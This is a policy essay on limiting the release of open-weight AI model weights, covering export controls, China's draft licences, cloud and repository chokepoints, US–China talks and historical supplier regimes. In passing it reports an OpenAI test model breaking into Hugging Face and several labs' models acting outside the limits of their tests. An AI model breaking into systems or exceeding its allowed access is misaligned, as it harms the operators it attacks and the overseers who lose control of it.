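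The control barely took effect. In May 2025 the Bureau said it would rescind the rule, told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). In mid-2026 Tech Policy Press still described the entry for weights as unenforced rather than repealed, so it may still have been law. Either way, no American export control restrained open release.

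A year later the Trump administration used a different route to control two closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. Commerce allowed some trusted partners back on 26 June, and Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The legal basis is uncertain. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export.

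The order worked within hours because only Anthropic had the weights. If the company had published them, the same order would have removed only one download page. The order also gave other governments another reason to want open weights. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron warned that the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. A coalition that asks France to give up the strongest open models will have to offer it some protection against losing access in this way.

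In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) starts from the June order and argues that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of their weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". A useful chokepoint would be a place where a few companies handle something that attackers need and can't easily copy. The developer's own servers qualify until the weights are uploaded. After that, advanced chips, the data centres that rent them out and services that run models for paying customers might still qualify.

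### China's draft licences

The state whose companies publish the strongest open models proposed an export control of its own on 16 October 2026. China's commerce and science ministries want to add 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies that need a licence to leave the country or may not leave at all. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists what would bring a large model's weights and other core technology under the rule:

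- at least $10^{26}$ operations in training, which no released Chinese model is thought to have used
- at least 2 trillion parameters, which Kimi K3 and three other Chinese models have
- a place in the world's top ten on a recognised measure of performance, usage, safety or efficiency, among others

The top-ten criterion could cover almost any leading model, because rankings disagree and a high place in one is enough. The parameter criterion is easier to avoid, since a company can build a model with slightly fewer than 2 trillion parameters. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule, which applies only if the model was also trained on "important data", such as data whose leak could endanger national security.

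The international texts have no release provision, and China's is the one government that could make one effective, but its draft export controls are much milder than they first appear. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the commerce ministry promises automatic licences for open-source development, which would let exports go ahead upon registration, and excludes technology that is already public. Moonshot would probably have to inform the ministry before posting a new model, but not persuade it to allow the release. Developers also have a reason to publish before the rule becomes final.

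Still, officials who know about every release in advance can more easily stop one. The ministry justified the controls by citing national security and misuse by "non-state actors or malicious entities", and the concern about misuse is close to the one behind a release limit. The draft also covers transfers of ownership to foreigners, so a company could not avoid the rule by selling them its technology. If Beijing ever refused licences for dangerous models, that would affect the supply of open weights more than any law in Paris or Seoul.

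Middle powers would have no say in how China used these licences. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, expects uncertainty for Indian businesses that run models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, though the controls would not cover access through websites and apps. The ministries took comments until 15 November. A foreign government could have used the comment period to ask for continued access to ordinary models and real checks on dangerous ones.

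### Repositories and rented computers

Most people still get published weights through a few companies. Hugging Face hosts many of the files, and cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft let customers use a model without downloading it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls on models but argues that firms providing access are often in the best position to act. The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism Threat* reports that Tech Against Terrorism, which helps online platforms deal with extremists, also prefers intervening at distribution and evaluation to banning open models.

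The model repository Hugging Face is an American company with an office in Paris, so both American and EU law apply to it. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting company that learns of illegal content must remove it promptly or risk liability. But publishing a model's weights is not generally illegal, so governments would first have to forbid particular models. Hugging Face could then recognise exact copies by a digital fingerprint. Even a little fine-tuning or compression changes the fingerprint, so staff would have to find altered versions some other way.

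A repository outside the coalition could undo much of this. Alibaba runs one in China called ModelScope, and people can also share files directly. Meta's first Llama model spread that way in March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving it to approved researchers.

Cloud companies have a stronger hold on large models because few people own the machines to run them. A model's weights take up roughly

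$$M = \frac{N \times b}{8}$$

bytes of memory, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $b$ is the number of bits that store each one. Compressed to 4 bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters need 1,400 gigabytes, or at least 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes apiece. A small criminal group would probably rent those. A model with 70 billion parameters needs only 35 gigabytes and runs on a good workstation, so checks on cloud customers will lose their force as developers fit dangerous abilities into smaller models.

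In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. A coalition could require the same check for anyone who wants to run a listed model, but it would have to include most countries with spare computing power. The Emirates matter more here than their open models would suggest, because they are building some of the largest data centres outside the United States and China. They also depend on American chips, and Washington can make customer checks a condition of the export licences. Japan, India and France have large cloud regions too. A patient attacker would need only one uncooperative host, though a single host is easier to pressure than thousands of people with downloaded files.

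### Washington tries to act alone

In the summer of 2026 the US government considered acting alone to restrict Chinese open models, for reasons that had little to do with a release limit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Chinese companies of using networks of fake accounts to collect answers from American models and training their own models on them, and he threatened sanctions. Other officials feared propaganda or hidden flaws in Chinese software. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Rogin and Frankel that the problem was that the models were Chinese, not that they were open.

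Within the administration, Bessent and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, reportedly wanted a harsher approach, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was more inclined to keep Chinese models available. The New York Times reported that the White House preferred banning particular models to a general ban, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, although Amodei publicly rejects a ban on open weights.

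Technology companies answered with the open letter against new restrictions, which Nvidia organised on 24 July and more than 230 companies and organisations had signed by September, according to Lawfare. Nvidia's text, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but it rejects prohibition because defenders need strong models too. An August version published by Microsoft (2026) favours "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". Such protections would often come too late for weights, because the demonstrated harm might be an attack with a model that is already on thousands of computers. The standard is sensible for products that their makers can recall.

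An incident in July supported the argument about defenders. OpenAI's test model broke into Hugging Face, which used an open model of Chinese origin in its defence because the safeguards on commercial closed models got in the way. A blanket American ban would have deprived Hugging Face of that model without affecting the attacker. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that bans invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate, and compares them with the tariffs that keep Chinese electric cars out of the United States.

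The clearest measure to follow was a procurement ban. According to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, an Energy Department notice of 27 October reported that the Department of Homeland Security had ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them, on grounds that included data security and supply-chain risks. Microsoft was still selling access to DeepSeek's R1 on its cloud, and Amazon had just added GLM-5.3. Such a ban may protect government data, but it leaves the weights online for everyone, including Americans outside the civil service.

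An import ban would affect more of the market but still not prevent a release. If the United States outlawed Kimi K3, American banks and cloud companies would stop using it, but Moonshot could keep releasing new models to the rest of the world, and an attacker in Texas could download one from a foreign site. The ban would not change the delay before dangerous abilities become public. Another proposal, making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, would have the same limitation.

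Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. The answers depend heavily on whether the ban covers publishing the weights or possessing them. A ban on publishing would apply to a handful of developers and be fairly easy to enforce domestically. To enforce a ban on possession, the police would have to search private computers for a file that looks like any other large file. Such a ban would also take working models away from ministries and hospitals that adopted them to avoid depending on foreign suppliers, so middle powers have more reason to oppose it.

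Closing a market could affect releases indirectly if enough buyers acted together. Chinese developers earn money abroad from hosted services and could lose that income. If the United States, the EU, India and Japan bought AI services only from companies that submit new models to tests and withhold those that fail, Moonshot might accept the tests to keep its customers. Stanford FSI suggests that middle powers could pool their purchasing power through shared procurement standards, though it proposes this to build an alternative to American and Chinese AI, not to influence releases. Washington alone can offer access only to its own market, where many buyers want the cheap models.

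### Non-state actors

All of these tools bind states and companies, but much of the concern about published weights involves terrorists and criminals. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, examines the spread of open models among malicious non-state actors and concludes that policy has not kept pace with innovation. In 2025, UNIDIR had set out to learn how such actors could get AI capabilities and whether existing non-proliferation and arms-control frameworks could help (*Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence*, 2025).

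*Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models, which run on their developers' servers. The record probably understates criminal use of open models, since Anthropic and OpenAI can see and report abuse of their services, whereas nobody keeps such records for a model on a private machine. RUSI wants Britain to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before serious criminals use them routinely. Police with a warrant can at least search a suspect's computer or ask a cloud company for records, and neither step requires blocking a model's release.

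The one relevant duty in international law that doesn't depend on Wassenaar comes from UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004. It obliges every state to keep materials and technology for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors, and defines these by reference to treaties, international arrangements and national control lists. If France or India put the weights of a model that helps to make pathogens on its national list, that country could argue that the resolution covers the weights and that other governments must control them too. Those governments could reply that one country's list doesn't bind them. The resolution also leaves each state to decide which laws are "appropriate" and "effective".

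## Could a coalition form without the middle powers?

The United States and China could agree to withhold dangerous weights without involving any other country. This would probably delay the release of such weights for a while, because the agreement would bind the companies that now publish the strongest open models, but only until the most capable country outside it, probably France, caught up. The agreement is less likely to last, because members' companies would lose customers to developers outside it and their governments would come under pressure to leave.

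A coalition can be easy to form and still be useless. Britain, Canada and Japan could perhaps agree on a pact within a year and keep it for a decade, since it would require little of them, but it would not delay the spread of frontier models while Chinese companies kept publishing theirs. A treaty among 190 states might work and last, but the models it was meant to restrict could be on thousands of computers before the negotiators finished.

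### Four possible coalitions

Proposals exist for four such coalitions, although only one of them deals with open weights.

Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper want the United States and China to start by working with each other. In The Wire China, they propose a working group of technical and policy experts from both countries that would meet regularly to compare concerns and methods. The group could later write shared standards for high-risk open-weight models and perhaps agree on "red lines" for both open and closed models.

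In the part of his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) on peace and government, Dario Amodei of Anthropic describes an "entente" of democracies, which the United States would presumably lead. Its members would keep advanced chips from their rivals and offer other countries a share in the benefits of AI in return for support. That bargain could also include a release limit.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a broad treaty organisation that would certify states whose AI regulation meets an agreed standard. Members would refuse to import goods that rely on AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states chips. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) calls for middle powers to reach an agreement first and then use economic pressure to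 bring in the two superpowers.

The table applies each design to a limit on releasing weights.

| Coalition | Members it needs | Likely leakage | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China understanding | The two governments | French developers first, then others as they catch up | Both governments promote open models, and neither has offered a limit |
| US-led allies | The United States and every ally with capable developers | Chinese companies, at once | It leaves out the main supplier |
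| Broad treaty | Every state whose developers could reach the threshold | Little, if those states join and comply | Negotiations are slow, and each objector can weaken the text |
| Agreement begun by middle powers | France, South Korea, Canada, the Emirates and others | Chinese companies at once, and American ones if they choose | The members do not control the strongest models |

The allied group would be the most familiar diplomatically but would achieve the least, because by the earlier calculation no coalition without China gains any delay. The United States would also have to ask its allies to accept a limit on something it promotes at home.

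An agreement started by middle powers has the same gap, but its members have some leverage. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need. If the Netherlands and South Korea made supplies conditional on release limits, both superpowers would have to respond, probably with threats. So far, the Dutch government has restricted ASML's exports largely at American urging. Brookings argues that middle powers can preserve "meaningful technological agency" by acting together, but it means having a choice between American and Chinese suppliers, not limiting what those suppliers publish.

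Middle powers could more realistically draft a provision on releasing frontier models. No international text has one, and countries have not agreed on a threshold to include in it. France, Canada and South Korea could write both, test them on their own developers and publish the results. The United States and China could then adopt the tested wording.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

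Open models may have come up at the first of three meetings that Trump and Xi held between May and November 2026. American media reported that the agenda for the May meeting in Beijing included autonomous weapons, AI systems that behave unexpectedly, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors. Loke and Casper point out that nobody has officially confirmed this.

At the September meeting in Washington, the governments set up a dialogue and promised a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that says the dialogue is "to exchange views on risks and benefits". According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the text defined an incident and who would answer at each end. The channel could help if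 a model escaped its developer's control and broke into computers in the other country. It would help much less with published weights, because neither government could take them back after a warning.

Trump told reporters that weekend that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead should not open its technology to a rival, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

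Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closest to addressing release on 10 November, when he said in a speech that he expected the US and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange would fall short even of a duty to test, because a government can share its methods without requiring any company to use them. But a release limit needs tests that both governments trust, which are now missing, and the exchange could supply them.

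When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called for coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). His call was general, and no public statement from the talks mentions withholding weights. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to some advanced chips, over Chinese objections. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that a "grand bargain" or an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

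The rivalry makes even a narrow limit awkward to propose. In September Bessent said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won the AI race. The same day, American security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others of extracting billions of tokens from American models, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. If Washington now asked Chinese companies to stop publishing their best models, Beijing could reasonably suspect that the aim was to protect American sales.

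Both governments have a reason to worry, since models from both countries have acted outside the limits of their tests. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 as one such model, along with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Loke and Casper add that a serious incident with an open model would probably turn the public in both countries against open models.

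They also argue that open weights are unusually easy to verify. Anyone can download a published model and check it against a standard, so neither government has to trust the other's inspectors. This is a good argument for standards on published models, such as a minimum resistance to having safeguards removed, but a weaker one for a limit on publication. Each government would see at once if the other broke its promise, because the model would be online. But neither could tell in advance whether an unpublished model was above the threshold unless the developer let government experts examine it.

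### Why China publishes, and why it might stop

Chinese companies publish their models partly because they are short of computing power. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5% of America's computing power. Publishing lets programmers abroad improve the models for free and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to them. It also helps companies win trust. Li Zixuan, a director at Zhipu, said American customers would not accept a hosted service from a Chinese company, so Zhipu had to be open to reach them.

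A limit on the few most dangerous models would preserve most of these benefits. However, a company builds its reputation on its strongest model, which is the one a limit would most likely apply to.

Some in the industry also doubt that publishing model weights is dangerous yet. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that releasing the largest models changes little for China's security, since few people can run them at scale and the United States already has better ones. This argument is fair for a model as large as Kimi K3, but it will weaken as developers fit the same abilities into smaller models.

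Xi endorsed open models when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, urging countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). He then called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to prevent "abuses and malicious use", and for joint opposition to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. A Chinese diplomat could cite the call to prevent abuses to support a release limit, or the objection to overstretching national security to reject one.

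Colville argues in *AI Under Heaven* that Xi endorsed the idea of open source in terms broad enough to let China withhold frontier models if it needed to. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, reads the speech as a sign that Beijing will keep open source for now but demand more testing before release and set stricter rules on what companies may publish.

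Chinese officials had begun to worry about open models before the speech. Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that a September 2025 framework from the country's most influential AI standards body showed growing concern about the abuse of such models. In the summer of 2026, the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models, including open ones. The draft export licences of October probably grew out of those talks. The standards body has also started drafting rules for how developers release and reuse open models, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

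Chinese scholars have gone further than any of the international texts. Cheung and Wang describe two proposals:

- Chen Bing of Nankai University suggests three tiers. Developers would register basic models, submit frontier models to a security assessment and export controls, and in principle not open-source technology that bears on national security.
- Huang Li wants the government to keep a "negative list". A developer could not publish weights that someone could use to work out how to make biological or chemical weapons, or to find weaknesses in computer systems.

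Huang's list is a full release provision, and it came from research that a major national fund supported. Neither the list nor Chen's set of tiers is law. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out that the government already has the power to limit open releases, and infers that officials had not used it because they were not worried enough. That inference was reasonable in July, but the October draft shows that officials have since become more interested in control.

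China may therefore limit releases because of its own security concerns rather than a bargain with Washington. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, expects China to have to "face up to the fact that some models will eventually become dangerous", as quoted in The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*. If China then kept those models for domestic use, the delay for the public would be the same as under a treaty. Japan and Singapore would lose their strongest base models without any say in the limit, so middle powers have a reason to want a negotiated limit before China sets its own.

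### The organisation in Shanghai

China has meanwhile built its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be based in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), WAICO's aims include global governance and making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes WAICO as a way for China to lead the drafting of international rules.

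Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* lists Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and South Africa as founding members of the organisation, but not France, India, Japan, South Korea or the United Arab Emirates. The list matches the regional totals in The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. That leaves China as the only member whose developers seem likely to publish a frontier model soon, so the organisation could not by itself close the gaps in a US–China agreement.

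The new organisation could still make it harder for China to adopt a limit on releasing models. Cheung and Wang compare the organisation with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded a decade ago to lend to developing countries, and argue that its members get access to models instead of loans. If China stopped publishing its best weights, it would be withholding the models it had invited members to share. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years, but these would be a poor substitute for access to the models.

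The organisation might equally make releases easier to limit. Homeland Security News Wire suggests that an institution that can distribute a resource can also ration it. China could withhold a dangerous model's weights and let members use the model through Chinese servers, much as American companies sell access to their models.

Schaefer won't believe WAICO is gaining traction until a broader range of countries joins. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank offers some reason to expect that, since Britain, France and Germany became founding members in 2015 despite American objections. But they expected the bank to bring them contracts and influence, and WAICO has yet to show that its members will get much they could not download anyway.

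### Supplier groups that began small

Governments have controlled dangerous goods through small groups before. In May 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The next year, seven supplier states began to meet in London: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, Canada, France, Japan and West Germany. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published agreed conditions for nuclear exports in 1978. The group now has 48 members.

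The founders chose members for what they could export. France did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, but it could export a plant for extracting plutonium, so a group without it would have failed. It had agreed to sell one to Pakistan, but withdrew from the deal in 1978 under American pressure. The United States and the Soviet Union also cooperated while they had missiles aimed at each other, which gives some hope for a US–China agreement on model weights.

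The Australia Group has a similar history. It first met in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and investigators found that some of the ingredients had come through ordinary trade. Fifteen countries and the European Commission took part. Members control agreed lists of chemicals, germs and equipment under their own laws, and consult before approving a sale that another member has refused. South Korea joined in 1996 and India in 2018.

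Both groups could start without every supplier because physical goods run out. A factory that bought one shipment of a chemical needed another, so a supplier that joined late still reduced the total supply. But a developer that publishes weights makes them available to everyone at once, and anyone who downloads them can pass them on. If France joined a coalition to restrict weight releases a year after Mistral had published a dangerous model, its joining would not remove the copies already downloaded.

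The history of centrifuges shows how much suppliers can control a technology when part of it is information. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The Nuclear Suppliers Group could not recall the drawings, but it could make the buyers' work slow and expensive because they still needed special steel, motors and uranium. With model weights, a supplier group has much less to control, mainly the chips and rented computers needed to run a large model.

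Supplier groups also decide who may buy, which creates lasting resentment. India long described the nuclear group as a cartel formed against it. The group exempted India from a central rule in 2008 but has not admitted it, because decisions require consensus and China objects. A coalition on model weights that started small would need an entry rule that no single member could use to block a rival, such as automatic admission for any state that adopts the limit and accepts inspection.

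### The Montreal Protocol's trade bans and aid

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows how a treaty can start with some states and draw in the rest. Three of its provisions bear on a weights agreement:

- It took effect only after at least eleven ratifications, from parties that used two-thirds of the controlled chemicals. No early signatory had to give up its industry while the main users carried on.
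- Parties had to stop buying the chemicals from states outside the treaty, and later stopped selling to them. A government that stayed out lost markets and supplies.
- Developing countries got ten extra years to comply. From 1990 they also got money from a fund that began with $160 million for three years, and would grow by $80 million if China and India joined.

China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, also joined in 1992, probably in part because of the trade rules. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified.

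An agreement on releasing model weights could take effect once every state with a developer within, say, a year of the frontier had signed it. The United States, China and France might be enough at first. No government would then have to restrain its companies while a close competitor remained free, which would make signing easier and leaving early less tempting. The list of required signatories would need regular revision as other countries caught up.

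The Montreal Protocol's trade measures would work poorly for model weights. Customs officers cannot stop a download as they can a cylinder of gas, and even with gas, smugglers brought plenty into the United States in the 1990s. A country outside the treaty that made 1% of the chemicals also did roughly 1% of the harm, while one developer outside a weights coalition could publish a model for the whole world. Members would have to restrict something else that an outsider needs, such as chips, cloud services or the right to sell AI products in their markets. Trager and colleagues rely on the same kind of pressure.

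Aid would transfer better, but a powerful open model is harder to replace than a coolant. A refrigerator with a new coolant still keeps food cold, and no foreign government can switch it off. A state that agrees to do without an open model would get access to a closed one, which somebody else controls.

### Terms that might bring in pro-open states

France and the other pro-open states would probably want four things from an agreement.

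The middle powers would want limits on open release to depend on tested ability, so that weaker models stay open. Computing power alone would be the wrong measure, because some strong Chinese models fall below the EU's threshold. If the test were whether a model substantially helps an untrained person make a pathogen, nearly all national language models could stay open. The Chinese proposals for tiers and a negative list work in a similar way, so this approach could appeal to both Beijing and Paris.

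Middle powers might accept delayed release more readily than a permanent ban. A rule could let members publish a model twelve months after the first closed model reached the same level of danger. If an American company reached that level in January and Mistral did in July, Mistral would wait six months and publish the following January. During the wait, it could sell access to the model from its own servers. The rule would also require American companies to disclose when their unreleased models reached that level, because otherwise nobody would know when the twelve months began. For models that help people make pathogens, an agreement would need a longer delay or a permanent ban, because defences take longer to build.

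Pro-open states would want assured access to the closed models in the meantime. A hospital in Lyon or a bank in Mumbai that cannot download the best model would need assurance that it could keep renting it at a fair price. Researchers would need access too. Hanna Foerster, who studies computer security at Cambridge, says that some companies give special access to people working on defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Hall (2026) reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that open models give these academics an alternative.

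Finally, they would want a share in the testing. A French government that withheld Mistral's model because of an American test would look foolish at home if the test was wrong. The members could appoint joint teams and require, for instance, that examiners from two countries agree before a model counts as dangerous. The international network of AI safety institutes, which began in 2024 with France, Japan and South Korea among its members, would be a natural starting point, though China was not a founding member. Joint teams would need to see unreleased models, and Trump's remark about not opening up American technology is a direct obstacle to that.

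States would weigh these terms differently. India has few developers near the frontier and would care most about cheap access. France has Mistral to protect, so it would care more about the threshold and the length of the delay. The Emirates want to host data centres, and a coalition could offer them closed models to run there.

### Nineteen days without Claude

Assured access became much harder to promise after June 2026, when the Commerce Department's licence order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, and Fable stayed off for nineteen days.

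The episode was short, and the US government had a security reason for the order, since Mythos could find software flaws on its own. But the order covered all foreigners, so it hurt allies as well as rivals. It also showed that a company can keep a promise only as far as its government allows. Even if Anthropic had signed a ten-year contract with the French health service, it would have had to cut off the service's access that afternoon.

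A small calculation shows why a short suspension can do lasting damage. Let $A$ be the yearly value of access to a closed model, $r$ the chance that the supplier's government cuts it off during the year, and $L$ the loss if it does. The expected value of the promise is

$$V = (1-r)A - rL.$$

The loss can be several times the yearly value, because offices and factories will have come to depend on the model. Take $A = 100$ and $L = 300$:

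| Chance of a cut-off in a year | Expected value of the promise |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 2% | 92 |
| 10% | 60 |
| 25% | 0 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. A government that estimated the risk at 2% in May and 10% in July would value the same offer a third less, even though service had resumed. It would also sensibly avoid building anything important on the model, which would reduce its benefit from joining.

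China can't simply offer a more reliable alternative, because its commerce ministry spent part of the summer discussing how to limit foreign access, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Chinese legal scholars make the same point about closed models in general. Cheung and Wang cite the argument that the owner of a closed model can always cut off its users, even when the owner is a domestic company, and that only having the weights removes the risk.

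A coalition could strengthen the promise in several ways, though none would guarantee it. A treaty approved by the US Senate would be firmer than a statement by one administration, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties. American companies could place sealed copies of their models in data centres in France or Japan, where local operators could run them but not extract the weights. That would protect users against a sudden order to cut off access, but each copy would give thieves another target. Buying from both American and Chinese suppliers would spread the risk, unless both governments cut off access at the same time.

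The agreement could also release members from their duty to withhold weights if they lost access to the closed models. France, for example, would withhold Mistral's weights only while French users could reach those models. This would give the United States a strong reason to keep its promise of access. But a trade dispute could then lead to the release of dangerous weights, which would stay online after the dispute ended. A financial penalty would be safer, if the United States would agree to pay one.

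### Whether the terms entrench the leaders

Supporters of open models have a serious objection, which is that a release limit would favor closed companies. OpenAI and Anthropic already keep their best weights private, so a limit would not change what they do, while Moonshot and Mistral would have to give up their main way of competing. The leading companies would then sell access to the governments that had removed their competition. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that he doubts restrictions on American developers would keep capable models from malicious users elsewhere, and he questions leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies.

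The worry also has support in the US government. Bessent told a House committee in September that large laboratories must not achieve "regulatory capture" and called for more open models, according to Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Xi's objection to putting one country's security above others' would serve the same purpose in an international negotiation.

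The reply is weaker against a limit on biology than against one on cyberattacks. Few businesses need a model that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, so Mistral's ordinary customers would lose little if it withheld that ability from the public. Mistral could also publish a version trained without the dangerous knowledge, if examiners found that fine-tuning did not restore it. Cyber ability is much harder to separate from what customers pay for. A model that repairs a large program well will usually be good at finding its flaws, and Mistral advertises Large 4 on those skills. A strict cyber threshold could therefore shut open developers out of the most valuable part of the market.

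A fair agreement would have to place obligations on the closed companies too. Members could require them to offer access on equal terms to users in every member state, to open their unreleased models to joint testing, and to accept the same halt on selling a model whose safeguards fail. Each restriction could also expire after a fixed period unless examiners from several countries voted to renew it, since a cyber ability that is dangerous today may be harmless once software makers have fixed the flaws it can find. American companies would probably resist most of these conditions. If they succeeded, France and India would have good reason to stay out.
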